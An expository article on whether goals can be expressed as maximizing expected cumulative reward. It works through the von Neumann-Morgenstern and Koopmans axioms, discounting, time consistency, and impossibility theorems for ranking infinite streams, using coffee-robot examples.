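# The reward hypothesis as a theorem: axioms under which goals can be expressed as maximizing expected cumulative reward

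## The reward hypothesis and the expected-utility theorem used to test it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a single number, or scalar, that the program receives after each step. The reward hypothesis is the claim that every goal can be expressed as maximizing this reward. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, stated it in one sentence in 2004. The sentence is about "all of what we mean by goals and purposes". Sutton proposed that this can be "well thought of" as the "maximization of the expected value of the ..." of a single number, the reward, that the agent has "received".

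Researchers often assume that reward can express any goal, as Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) note in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) count the reward hypothesis as one of the three dogmas in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) set it beside John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Together, the two statements imply that solving reinforcement learning is enough to build artificial intelligence. If the hypothesis fails for some goal, no reward can express that goal, and a program that learns perfectly from whatever reward its designer picks will pursue something else.

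As Murphy (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning*, whether the hypothesis is true depends on what "goals and purposes" means. Researchers have read the phrase in several ways. Once it is defined exactly, the hypothesis can be proved or disproved mathematically, usually with a theorem about choice under risk that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s.

### States, histories and three kinds of total

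Reinforcement learning divides the world into an agent, which learns and decides, and an environment, which is everything else. Suppose the agent is an office robot standing in a kitchen beside a full pot of coffee. At each step it can carry a cup to a colleague down the hall and come back, or it can wait. These are its two actions. Its state is its situation at the start of a step. This example has only one state because the robot starts every step in the kitchen beside a full pot.

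A transition is one step of experience. Some authors record it as an observation and an action, others as a state, an action and the next state. The robot has two possible transitions, d for a delivery and w for a wait. A history, or trajectory, is a finite sequence of transitions, so dw is a delivery followed by a wait. The empty history ε has length zero. A policy gives the action, or the probabilities of actions, in each situation. In the most general case, it may depend on the whole history.

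Suppose the designer gives the robot a reward of 1 for each delivery and 0 for each wait. The return combines these rewards, usually in one of three ways. In an episodic task, the interaction ends after finitely many steps and the return is the sum of the rewards. In a discounted task, the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + ⋯, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For a task that never ends, one can also use the average reward, which is the limit of the total after n steps divided by n.

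The choice matters when comparing two policies, Rush and Steady. Rush delivers on the first three steps and then waits forever, while Steady delivers on every tenth step.

| Total | Rush | Steady |
|---|---|---|
| Episodic, ending after 10 steps | 3 | 1 |
| Discounted, γ = 0.9 | 2.71 | 0.59 |
| Discounted, γ = 0.99 | 2.97 | 9.55 |
| Average reward | 0 | 0.1 |

The rewards are the same in every row, but Rush wins the first two and Steady the last two, so the goal also depends on how the rewards are totalled. Murphy gives two reasons for discounting. It keeps an endless sum finite as long as the rewards are bounded, and it favours reaching a goal sooner. One can also interpret 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction stops at the next step. Then a robot with γ = 0.9 would last about ten steps on average, barely long enough for Steady's first cup, and one with γ = 0.99 would last about a hundred.

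Bowling and colleagues cover the three totals with one definition. They compare two policies' expected running totals after n steps, discounted or not, and prefer the policy whose total is at least as large at every n from some point on. Without discounting, Rush's total stays at 3. Steady's total reaches 3 at step 30 and passes it at step 40, so Steady is better. They prove that a policy with a higher average reward is always preferred under this definition.

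### Goals as rankings of lotteries

Testing the hypothesis requires a description of goals that does not already mention reward. Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a preference relation over lotteries, which are probability distributions over histories. The relation specifies which of any two lotteries is at least as good as the other. The environment limits which lotteries the agent can bring about, but it is not part of the goal.

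Lotteries are needed because a policy rarely leads to one certain history. If the robot tosses a fair coin at each of two steps to decide whether to deliver, it produces dd, dw, wd and ww with probability 1/4 each. A ranking of the four histories does not determine whether this lottery is better than getting wd for certain. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that ranking x above y and y above z does not determine the choice between y and an even chance of x or z. That choice depends on how much better x is, which a ranking of lotteries captures.

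Lotteries can be mixed, with pA + (1 − p)B denoting lottery A with probability p and lottery B otherwise. Only the final probabilities count, so a lottery over lotteries is also a lottery. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, gives an example with three outcomes in which mixing (0.7, 0.3, 0) with weight 0.6 and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) with weight 0.4 yields (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

### The four axioms

The von Neumann-Morgenstern (vNM) axioms apply to any lotteries A, B and C. A ≽ B means that A is at least as good as B, and A ~ B means that each is at least as good as the other.

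*Completeness* means that for any options A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A. Being equally happy with an apple and a banana satisfies the axiom, because indifference is a judgement, but finding justice and mercy impossible to compare violates it. Li calls the axiom an idealization because people sometimes find options hard to compare.

*Transitivity* requires that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. The standard defence is the money pump. Suppose someone strictly prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to chocolate, and chocolate to an apple. Starting with the apple, he pays a cent to swap it for chocolate, another to swap the chocolate for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for the apple. He ends up with the apple he started with and has lost three cents.

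*Independence* means that, for every p strictly between 0 and 1, pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C exactly when A ≽ B. Bowling and colleagues illustrate it with two coins that have the same probability of heads. One gives an apple on heads, the other gives a banana, and both give chocolate on tails. Someone who prefers the apple to the banana must prefer the first coin, whatever the probability of heads. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh argue for this by imagining that the coin has already landed but is still covered. If it shows tails, the choice makes no difference, and if it shows heads, the apple is better. Independence is still the most disputed of the four axioms, and experiments going back to Maurice Allais suggest that people violate it.

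*Continuity* requires that if A ≽ B ≽ C, there is a probability p at which pA + (1 − p)C ~ B. Suppose the robot's colleague likes an early cup best, a late cup less, and no cup least. The colleague must then find some gamble between an early cup and no cup exactly as good as a late cup for certain. The axiom fails for anyone who considers some outcome so terrible that no gain would justify any chance of it, however small.

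The theorem is that a preference relation satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u, which assigns a number to each history, such that A ≽ B exactly when the expected value of u under A is at least its expected value under B. So the "expected value" in Sutton's sentence has its own justification in the axioms, and anyone who objects to it must say which axiom they reject.

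The utility function is unique up to positive affine transformation. If u represents the preferences, so does v = au + b for any a > 0 and any b, and no other function does. A single utility value therefore has no meaning by itself, but the ratio of two utility differences is fixed. The same is true of temperature scales. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and different degree sizes, but if one rise in temperature is twice another in Celsius, it is also twice the other in Fahrenheit.

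Li also wrote a proof of the theorem for finitely many outcomes in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step. But the continuity axiom, as printed, is too strong. Even when the middle lottery ties with the best one, it requires some mixture of the best and worst lotteries to be preferred to the middle one. This contradicts independence, so the printed axioms hold only for a preference relation that is indifferent between all lotteries. The ordinary theorem requires such a mixture only when the middle lottery lies strictly between the other two.

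The axioms remain the usual starting point. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) derives both reward and discount from preferences that satisfy them, but it applies them only to chance in the environment, not to the randomness in an agent's own choices.

### Finding the numbers

The proof of the theorem also gives a method for measuring utility. Suppose the robot works for at most two steps, and the colleague wants one cup, preferably early, and would find a second a nuisance. The colleague's ranking, from best to worst, is dw, wd, dd, ww.

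We assign the best history, dw, the value 1 and the worst, ww, the value 0. The colleague then chooses between getting wd, the single late cup, for certain and a gamble that yields dw with probability p and ww otherwise. The colleague takes the gamble at p = 0.95, takes the late cup at p = 0.5, and is indifferent at p = 0.8, so u(wd) = 0.8. We assume the same procedure gives a break-even point of 0.5 for dd, two cups, so u(dd) = 0.5.

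Continuity guarantees that a break-even point exists, and independence guarantees that it is unique, because a larger chance of the best history is always better. For example, gambles with 0.8 and 0.7 chances of dw, and ww otherwise, both give dw with probability 0.7 and ww with probability 0.2. They differ only in the remaining 0.1, where the first gives dw and the second gives ww.

Lotteries can be scored using the same gambles. Suppose a policy tosses a fair coin at each step to choose between delivering and waiting, so each of the four histories has probability 1/4. By independence, we can replace each history with the gamble between dw and ww that the colleague finds equally good, so wd becomes a 0.8 chance of dw, and dd a 0.5 chance. This reduces the lottery to a single gamble between dw and ww, with a (1 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0)/4 = 0.575 chance of dw. That chance is the policy's expected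 utility, which is higher than the 0.5 for delivering at both steps and lower than the 0.8 for waiting first and then delivering. Completeness and transitivity ensure that comparing every lottery with such gambles gives one consistent ranking.

If the colleague had started from 7 and −3 instead of 1 and 0, the values would have been 7, 5, 2 and −3, and the coin-tossing policy would have scored 2.75. Every comparison would have the same result. On either scale, the difference in value between no cup and a late cup is four times the difference between a late cup and an early one.

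When histories can be of any length, there are infinitely many of them, and perhaps no best or worst. The recipe then uses two fixed histories as reference points, with utilities 0 and 1. If a history h is better than the upper reference, its utility is u(h) = 1/p, where p is the probability that makes a gamble between h (with probability p) and the lower reference (otherwise) exactly as good as getting the upper reference for certain. For example, if p is one half, h has a utility of 2.

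### A reward that depends on the whole history

A utility function scores complete histories, whereas Sutton's reward arrives step by step. Getting from one to the other takes a single line. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for a transition t that follows a history h as the change in utility that t brings:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h),

where h·t is h with t added at the end. Now let a history consist of the transitions t₁, t₂, …, tₙ, and write hᵢ for its first i transitions, with h₀ = ε. The rewards add up to

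[u(h₁) − u(ε)] + [u(h₂) − u(h₁)] + … + [u(hₙ) − u(hₙ₋₁)] = u(hₙ) − u(ε).

The sum telescopes because all the intermediate terms cancel. Adding a constant to utility doesn't change the preferences it represents, so one can set u(ε) = 0, which makes the total reward of a history equal to its utility. Maximizing expected total reward is then the same as maximizing expected utility. The argument needs no discounting and works for every length n, so it also covers endless tasks when one compares running totals.

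For the robot, suppose that doing nothing is as bad as waiting, so u(ε) = u(w) = 0, and that a single delivery with no further steps is as good as dw, so u(d) = 1. The rewards are then as follows.

| History so far | Reward for a delivery | Reward for a wait |
|---|---|---|
| ε (nothing yet) | 1 | 0 |
| w | 0.8 | 0 |
| d | −0.5 | 0 |

Two deliveries earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, as they should.

The vNM axioms alone are therefore enough to make the hypothesis true, if "reward" may mean any number computed from everything that has happened so far. This result is weak because the reward is only the utility function divided into steps, and is just as complicated. Even this robot, with two transitions, has 1,048,576 histories of length 20, and the reward on the twentieth step may differ for each of them. Bowling and colleagues object that such a reward requires a complete memory of the past, which a limited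 agent, or a limited observer who gives out the rewards, may not have. The agent generally also needs that memory to act well. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh describe a small world in which two routes lead to the same junction and two exits lead out of it. The vNM axioms allow an agent to prefer one exit after the first route and the other after the second. Similarly, the coffee robot should deliver if it has waited and wait if it has delivered.

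Most researchers use "reward" in a narrower sense, to mean a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest transition. The standard algorithms rely on this property. With a Markov reward and a fixed discount factor γ, the return from now on equals the next reward plus γ times the return after that. If the next state also depends only on the present state and action, an algorithm can learn one value for each state, regardless of how the agent got there. Markov rewards don't suit every task. Murphy gives the example of an agent in the video game Minecraft that is told to shear a sheep for its wool. A single frame may not show whether the agent has done so, and the researchers who built the reward for such tasks scored a run of recent frames instead.

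Discounting can account for some dependence on the past. If a wait multiplies the value of everything after it by 0.8, a delivery can have the same reward of 1 early or late, and the late cup is still worth 0.8. But discounting cannot account for the second cup. For dd to be worth 0.5, the first delivery would have to multiply the value of the second by −0.5, and a discount factor cannot be negative. Both features of the colleague's taste satisfy the vNM axioms, so those axioms cannot distinguish them. The remaining problem is to find the further conditions on preferences under which a reward can depend on the latest transition alone.

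## 1960 to 1972: Koopmans' axioms for discounting a stream of outcomes

Economists worked on a simpler version of this problem long before reinforcement-learning researchers. In 1937 Paul Samuelson proposed valuing an endless stream of outcomes x₁, x₂, x₃, … by the discounted sum u(x₁) + γu(x₂) + γ²u(x₃) + ⋯, where u is a utility function for a single period's outcome and γ is a constant discount factor below 1. This has been the usual method since. Here u works like a Markov reward, because the value of an outcome does not depend on what came before it.

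In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, Koopmans (1960) started from a ranking of whole streams of outcomes and looked for conditions on the ranking that imply discounting. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* compares this approach to von Neumann and Morgenstern's method for lotteries.

### The five postulates

Every outcome in a stream is certain. Suppose the robot's colleague ranks schedules that fix how much coffee arrives each day, forever, starting today. Each day's amount can be anything from 0 to 3 cups. If x is a schedule, (a, x) is the schedule that gives a today and starts x tomorrow. Koopmans assumed that some utility function U represents the ranking, and imposed five postulates on it.

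*Continuity* means that a small change to a stream makes only a small change to its utility. Koopmans measured the distance between two streams by the largest gap in any one period, so an extra cup in a thousand years is as big a change as an extra cup tomorrow. *Recursive Utility* (Becker and Boyd, 2002) explains that this choice matters because, under some other definitions of distance that compare only finitely many periods at a time, continuity already implies that the distant future hardly counts.

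*Sensitivity* means that the first period sometimes matters, so there are amounts a and b and a continuation x for which (a, x) is better than (b, x). Ranking streams by their long-run average violates this because changing the amount in a single period doesn't change the average.

*Limited independence* has two halves. If (a, x) ≽ (b, x) for one continuation x, the same holds for every continuation, so the ranking of today's outcomes does not depend on the future. If (a, x) ≽ (a, y) for one first outcome a, the same holds for every first outcome. The first half is violated by the colleague who finds a second cup a nuisance, for whom a cup today is better than none if no cup comes tomorrow and worse than none if one does.

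*Stationarity* means that (a, x) ≽ (a, y) if and only if x ≽ y. Removing a shared first outcome and moving everything else one period earlier leaves the ranking unchanged. Someone who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow must therefore prefer one apple in 30 days to two in 31, since the 30 shared days can be removed one at a time. The person holds both preferences today, and the postulate does not restrict what they will want in 30 days.

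The fifth postulate is that *a best stream and a worst stream* exist. For the colleague, these might be three cups of coffee every day and no coffee ever.

### The recursive form

These postulates imply that utility can be computed from two numbers, one for the present and one for the future. Becker and Boyd give a short proof.

Fix any continuation c and define u(a) = U(a, c). If u(a) = u(b), then (a, c) and (b, c) are equally good, so by limited independence (a, x) and (b, x) are equally good for every x. The first outcome therefore affects utility only through the number u(a). Similarly, if U(x) = U(y), stationarity makes (a, x) and (a, y) equally good for every a, so the continuation affects utility only through U(x). It follows that there is a function V with

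U(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = V(u(x₁), U(x₂, x₃, …)).

V, which economists call the aggregator, increases in both arguments. They call U recursive because the equation applies again to the stream that starts in the second period, and so on.

The discounted sum has the aggregator V(u, U) = u + γU, but others satisfy all five postulates too. Becker and Boyd discuss one from the work of Larry Epstein and Allan Hynes in which consumption changes the discount factor. Let each outcome a have a factor f(a) between 0 and 1, smaller for better outcomes, and let

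U(a, x) = f(a) × (U(x) − 1).

Suppose the factors for 0, 1, 2 and 3 cups are 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. A difference in future utility then shrinks by a tenth after a day without coffee and by half after a day with three cups. The colleague discounts the future more heavily after better days, so no single γ describes the preferences.

### Why impatience follows

Before Koopmans, economists such as Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk had treated impatience as a fact of human psychology. Frank Ramsey, who studied how much a nation should save, called discounting "ethically indefensible". Koopmans did not include a preference for having good things early among his postulates, and Becker and Boyd report that he was surprised to find that the postulates imply one.

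Koopmans defines impatience as a preference for getting the better of two outcomes first. If a is better than b, then (a, b, x) is better than (b, a, x), where x is the rest of the stream.

We can see how this follows by looking first at two alternating streams, A = (a, b, a, b, …) and B = (b, a, b, a, …). A is a followed by B, and B is b followed by A. Suppose B were at least as good as A. Then

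U(B) = V(u(b), U(A)) ≤ V(u(b), U(B)) < V(u(a), U(B)) = U(A),

which is a contradiction. So A is better than B. The proof uses only the fact that V increases in both arguments.

Extending this result to a single swap requires another of Koopmans' results. If the same block of outcomes is put in front of a stream again and again, the utility approaches that of repeating the block for ever. Suppose a continuation x has a utility between U(B) and U(A). Putting ab in front of x cannot lower its utility, because each further ab would then lower it again, and the utility could never approach U(A). By the same reasoning, putting ba in front cannot raise it. So (a, b, x) is at least as good as x, which is at least as good as (b, a, x). At least one of these comparisons is strict. If neither block changed the utility of x, repeating them would not change it either, and x would be exactly as good as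 both A and B, which is impossible. Therefore (a, b, x) is strictly better than (b, a, x), which means that the better outcome should come first.

This argument does not cover continuations better than A or worse than B. Koopmans likewise claimed impatience only "for certain broad classes of programs", which he described as zones. In the coffee example above, the zone includes everything, because having three cups today and none tomorrow gives a utility 0.4 higher than the reverse order, whatever follows.

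*Stationary Utility and Time Perspective* (Diamond, Koopmans and Williamson, 1962; published in *Econometrica* in 1964) examines how the difference in utility between two streams changes when both are delayed by one period and given the same first outcome. According to Becker and Boyd, the paper showed that one can always choose the scale of U so that this difference does not grow, a property they call weak time perspective. Under the discounted sum, the difference shrinks by the factor γ. HET Website uses this shrinking to explain why discounting is necessary, but its argument assumes that utilities add up across periods, which the five postulates do not imply.

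In a later paper, printed in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Koopmans drew the stronger conclusion that no utility function over all streams can be neutral about timing and also satisfy the other postulates.

### A stronger independence condition gives a constant discount factor

The step from the recursive form to the discounted sum needs one more postulate, which Becker and Boyd call extended independence. For any outcomes a, b, c and d and any continuations x and y,

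(a, b, x) ≽ (c, d, x) if and only if (a, b, y) ≽ (c, d, y).

The ranking of what happens in the first two periods must not depend on what comes later. The coffee example with changing discount factors violates this condition, although it satisfies the other five.

| First two days | Then 3 cups every day | Then no coffee ever |
|---|---|---|
| 3 cups, then 0 | −1.40 | −5.0 |
| 2 cups, then 1 | −1.44 | −4.8 |

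The first plan is better if plenty of coffee follows, and the second is better if none does. This reversal cannot happen under the discounted sum, because the same continuation adds the same amount to both plans.

Koopmans proved in 1972 that adding this condition yields the discounted sum. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, give a simpler proof that starts with streams that are constant from some period on.

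The proof begins by using stationarity to spread independence over time. If the ranking of outcomes in periods 1 and 2 does not depend on the rest, then putting a shared outcome in front shows the same for periods 2 and 3, then for periods 3 and 4, and so on. Because these pairs overlap, a theorem by the economist William Gorman implies that the ranking of outcomes in any set of periods is independent of the others. Utility is then a sum, with a separate function for each period:

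v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + ⋯ + v_T(x_T) + (a term for the constant tail).

Stationarity requires that delaying two streams by one period not change their ranking, so v₂, v₃, v₄, … must rank streams in the same way as v₁, v₂, v₃, …. Like vNM utilities, such sums are unique except for their zero and unit. Once the zeros are set to match, each function is therefore the same multiple γ of the one before. If we write u for v₁, the function for period t is γᵗ⁻¹u.

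It remains to show that γ is below 1. Let R(a) be the value of receiving a in every period. After the first period, the same stream starts again, so R(a) = u(a) + γR(a). If γ were 1, u(a) would be 0 for every a, which violates sensitivity. So γ is not 1, and R(a) = u(a)/(1 − γ).

A γ above 1 leads to odd preferences. Suppose γ = 2, bread has utility 0 and cake has utility 1. Ten days of cake followed by bread for ever is worth 1 + 2 + 4 + ⋯ + 512 = 1,023, and bread for ever is worth 0. But cake for ever is worth 1/(1 − 2) = −1. The person prefers cake to bread for any finite number of days, and the more days the better, but prefers bread for ever to cake for ever. Bleichrodt and colleagues exclude this with a condition they call tail robustness. If a stream is better than getting b for ever, it must still be better when b replaces everything from some late enough period on, and a worse stream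 must likewise stay worse. Cake for ever is worse than bread for ever, but switching from cake to bread after any number of days makes the stream better than bread for ever, so γ = 2 fails the condition.

The discount factor is therefore between 0 and 1, and the preferences determine it uniquely. They also determine u up to a positive affine transformation.

### Unbounded utility

Bleichrodt and colleagues show that Koopmans' postulates imply that u is bounded, even without the fifth postulate. Koopmans did not intend this. Suppose outcomes are sums of money, more money is always better, and u has no upper limit. Then some streams grow so fast that their discounted sums are infinite, and all of these must rank above all the streams with finite sums. The group with finite sums has no best stream, because adding a little money in the first period improves any stream, and the group with infinite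 sums has no worst stream, because taking a little away makes any stream worse. Koopmans also assumed that the values of U fill an interval. An interval cannot be split into a lower part with no largest value and an upper part with no smallest value, so one of the two groups must be empty.

Their solution is to rank fewer streams. The ranking must cover every stream that is constant from some period on. It can also cover any other stream that is exactly as good as some constant stream and satisfies tail robustness. These two conditions hold exactly when the discounted sum is finite. The theorem then no longer requires best and worst streams, and it requires continuity only for streams that are eventually constant. For example, if consumption can grow by 5% per period and utility is proportional to consumption, γ must be below 1/1.05, or about 0.952. If utility is the square root of consumption,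 utility grows more slowly, and γ only has to be below about 0.976.

### Objections to extended independence

The economist John Hicks objected that what people would give up today for more consumption at a later date should depend on what they expect to consume around that date. A sum of separate utilities rules this out.

Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden (2006), in *Sustainable recursive social welfare functions*, object to extended independence on ethical grounds. They let each number in a stream be the well-being of one generation. They think one could reasonably prefer (1, 4, 5, 5, 5, …) to (2, 2, 5, 5, 5, …) without preferring (1, 4, 2, 2, 2, …) to (2, 2, 2, 2, 2, …), which extended independence forbids. The worst-off generation's sacrifice helps the second worst-off in the first pair, but in the second pair it helps a generation that would become the best-off of all.

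They also propose rules that can give the answers they find reasonable. One rule compares the first generation's well-being with the value of the rest of the stream. If the first generation's well-being is lower, the whole stream is worth 0.4 times that well-being plus 0.6 times the value of the rest. Otherwise, the whole stream is worth the same as the rest. Under this rule, the first pair scores 3.16 against 3.08, and the second 1.6 against 2. The rule is recursive and stationary, but it also gives up the first half of limited independence, because an improvement for the first generation raises the stream's value in some cases and not in others.

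The objection is strongest when the periods are generations with competing claims. It has less force for one person's coffee, although Hicks's objection still applies. A constant discount factor requires more than impatience or stationarity alone, so anyone who accepts the five original postulates can still reject it.

### Hyperbolic discounting and preference reversals

Stationarity is the condition that people seem to violate most clearly. In many experiments, people are more impatient about delays that start now than about equal delays that start later. Hyperbolic discounting describes this pattern. In its simplest form, an amount at delay d has weight 1/(1 + d) instead of γᵈ.

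Suppose someone can choose between receiving 10 at some point and 15 one step later, and that utility equals the amount. The table gives the discounted value of each option.

| Delay before the 10 | Weight 1/(1 + d) | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 against 7.5 | 10 against 13.5 | 10 against 7.5 |
| 1 | 5 against 5 | 9 against 12.15 | 5 against 3.75 |
| 10 | 0.91 against 1.25 | 3.49 against 4.71 | 0.0098 against 0.0073 |

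With hyperbolic weights, the person takes the 10 if it is available now but prefers to wait for the 15 if both are at least ten steps away. The preference reverses at a delay of 1, where the two are equally good. With a constant discount factor, the 15 is worth 1.5γ times as much as the 10, however long the delay. The person always waits if γ is above 2/3 and never waits if it is below.

The hyperbolic preferences in the table violate stationarity, but one person could hold all of them at the same moment. Whether she later abandons a plan depends on whether her weights restart as time passes. Suppose she plans today to wait for the 15 at step 11 rather than take the 10 at step 10. If her weights restart at step 10, the 10 is then worth 10 and the 15 is worth 7.5, so she changes her mind. If she keeps her original weights, 1/11 for step 10 and 1/12 for step 11, she sticks to her plan.

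### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, studied people who may revise their plans in this way. He argued that when discounting depends only on the distance from the present, a person keeps to her plans only if the discount factor is constant. Later writers often treated stationarity and time consistency as the same thing. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separated them by giving a person a preference relation for each date and defined three conditions on these relations.

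*Stationarity* means that delaying two payments by the same amount does not change how a person ranks them at a given date. *Time invariance* means that the person evaluates payments in the same way at every date, so a choice between one payment now and another in a week gets the same answer today and next month. *Time consistency* means that the ranking of two payments with fixed calendar dates stays the same as those dates approach.

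Halevy proves that any two of these conditions imply the third, and his experiment makes it easy to see why. He offered first-year students at the University of British Columbia $100 (or $10) at one date or a slightly different amount a week later, and recorded the later amount at which they switched. They made three such choices:

- today, between now and one week from now
- today, between four and five weeks from now
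- four weeks later, between now and one week from now

Stationarity implies that the switching point is the same in the first and second choices. Time invariance implies that it is the same in the first and third, and time consistency implies that it is the same in the second and third. If any two of these equalities hold, the remaining one also holds.

More than half of the students were time consistent, but only three-quarters of those made stationary choices. About half of the inconsistent students had stationary preferences, so their inconsistency came from preferences that had changed over the weeks. The results were similar in a second experiment, which gave a four-week choice a five-week delay and did not tell students beforehand that they would choose again. Hyperbolic discounting therefore explains only part of the inconsistency.

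The argument that a rational person should keep to her plans supports stationarity, and with it constant discounting, only if time invariance also holds. The philosopher Schwarz, in *Time consistency and stationarity*, gives an example in which time invariance looks unreasonable. Someone enjoys wine now and then, but not two days in a row. She had none yesterday and will have none tomorrow, so she wants wine today. She knows that she will have wine in nine days, so she does not want it in ten. Her preferences violate stationarity, yet she will still agree with her plan when day 10 comes. They also violate time invariance, because she wants wine today but on day 10 will not want wine that day, although her underlying taste will not have changed.

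Schwarz concludes that Halevy's definitions assume, despite Halevy's denial, that the value of an outcome does not depend on what comes before or after it. That assumption is less of a problem for money, which people can save, than for wine. Schwarz notes a related limitation in Koopmans' framework, where streams begin in the present and so cannot include wine that someone had yesterday.

Groups can have good reason to give up time invariance as well. Suppose a group averages the weights of two people with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9. The average is 1 for the present, 0.7 after one step and 0.53 after two. It falls by a smaller proportion in the second step than in the first, so the group's preferences are not stationary. The group can still follow its plans if it keeps the weight it first gave to each calendar date. *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*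 makes the general point that a group's preferences can be time consistent in this way, and argues that time invariance is often a poor standard for them.

### The absence of risk and action

Koopmans' framework contains no risk. The colleague knows exactly how much coffee will arrive on every future day, so the theorem does not determine how to rank a gamble between two schedules. Koopmans derives u from trade-offs between periods, such as how much extra coffee tomorrow makes up for less today, whereas the vNM utility function comes from choices between gambles. The two functions can differ, because someone may happily trade a cup today for slightly more tomorrow and still dislike gambling for coffee. In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Koopmans denied that differences in his utility scale had any physical or psychological meaning, even without risk.

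Because Koopmans' axioms leave out risk, real choices are also hard to interpret with them. Halevy points out that an immediate payment is certain while any later one might not arrive, so a person who seems to discount hyperbolically may simply be allowing for that risk.

The framework also has no actions. A stream lists what happens to the colleague, but there is no robot that chooses between delivering and waiting, and no environment that responds. To apply the theorem to reinforcement learning, we would have to replace each outcome with a transition and each deterministic stream with the lottery over histories that a policy produces.

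## From 1965: Why no numerical ranking of endless streams can treat all times equally

Koopmans' postulates imply impatience, so anyone who agrees with Ramsey that discounting is indefensible has to reject at least one of them. The reward hypothesis raises the same problem, because Sutton's statement of it uses an undiscounted cumulative sum. For an endless stream, that sum is often infinite. One cup of coffee a day and two cups a day both add up to infinity, although someone who likes coffee would rather have two. From 1965 on, economists asked whether some other score could rank endless streams while treating all times equally.

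### Finite anonymity and strong Pareto

In this literature, each entry of a stream is a utility, such as the well-being of one generation or the reward at one step. A fair and sensible ranking should satisfy two conditions.

*Finite anonymity* means that swapping finitely many periods of a stream leaves it equally good. For example, (5, 0, 1, 1, 1, …) is exactly as good as (0, 5, 1, 1, 1, …).

*Strong Pareto* means that a stream better in some period and worse in none is strictly better.

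Anonymity must be limited to finitely many swaps to be consistent with strong Pareto. The stream (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …) contains infinitely many 0s and 1s, so moving infinitely many entries can turn it into (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …). Anonymity without the limit would rank the two streams equally, but strong Pareto ranks the second strictly higher because the only difference is that its first entry is 1 instead of 0.

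Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, points out that the same two conditions describe a single agent who is perfectly patient, meaning indifferent to the order in which any finite set of payoffs arrives. The theorems therefore apply to one robot's rewards as much as to a succession of generations.

### Diamond's theorem: no continuous ranking

In *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, Diamond (1965) studied which sets of axioms imply impatience. His best-known result is that no complete, transitive and continuous ranking satisfies both finite anonymity and strong Pareto. Continuity means that if y is strictly better than x, then every stream close enough to y is also better than x. The distance between two streams is again their largest gap in any one period (the sup metric).

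Let x be a coffee schedule in which every fraction of a cup from 0 to 1 occurs on exactly one day. Let y be the same schedule, except that the day with no coffee gets half a cup. Then y is strictly better than x by strong Pareto.

But rearranging x can bring it very close to y. Six of the days in x have 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 cups. If we move the 0.5 to the day that had 0, and each of the other amounts to the day that had a tenth more, the empty day gets half a cup, as in y, and the other five days have a tenth of a cup less than in y. By finite anonymity, this schedule is exactly as good as x. With steps of a hundredth, fifty days fall short by a hundredth each, and with steps of a thousandth, 500 days fall short by a thousandth each. We can therefore get as close to y as we like with schedules that are only as good as x, so by continuity y cannot be better than x.

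### Basu and Mitra's theorem: no real-valued function

Giving up continuity does not make a numerical ranking possible. In 2003 Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved that no function assigning a real number to every stream satisfies both finite anonymity and strong Pareto, even if every entry is 0 or 1.

Suppose such a function W exists. List all the fractions strictly between 0 and 1 in some order, q₁, q₂, q₃, …. For each real number z between 0 and 1, let x(z) be the stream whose value in period n is 1 if qₙ is below z and 0 otherwise. Let y(z) be the same stream with its first 0 raised to 1. By strong Pareto, W(y(z)) is larger than W(x(z)), so the numbers from W(x(z)) to W(y(z)) form an interval.

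The table shows the first nine periods for z = 0.3 and z = 0.45.

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction qₙ | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/5 | 2/5 | 3/5 | 4/5 |
| x(0.3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y(0.3) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y(0.3) with periods 1 and 2 swapped | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x(0.45) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

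The main step is to show that the interval for 0.45 lies entirely above the interval for 0.3. The stream x(0.45) has a 1 wherever x(0.3) has one, and also in the infinitely many periods whose fractions lie between 0.3 and 0.45. The stream y(0.3) is better than x(0.45) only in period 1, where we raised the 0. Swapping periods 1 and 2 of y(0.3) removes this advantage and, by finite anonymity, does not change its value. The swapped stream is nowhere better than x(0.45) and is worse in period 7 and infinitely many later periods, so by strong Pareto W(y(0.3)) is smaller than W(x(0.45)).

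The same argument works for any two real numbers, because infinitely many fractions lie between them. (Sometimes the larger number's stream already has a 1 in the raised period, so no swap is necessary.) So there is one interval for each real number between 0 and 1, and no two overlap. Each interval contains a fraction, and these fractions are all different, so there would be at least as many fractions as real numbers. But one can list all the fractions, and Georg Cantor proved that one cannot list all the real numbers, so W does not exist.

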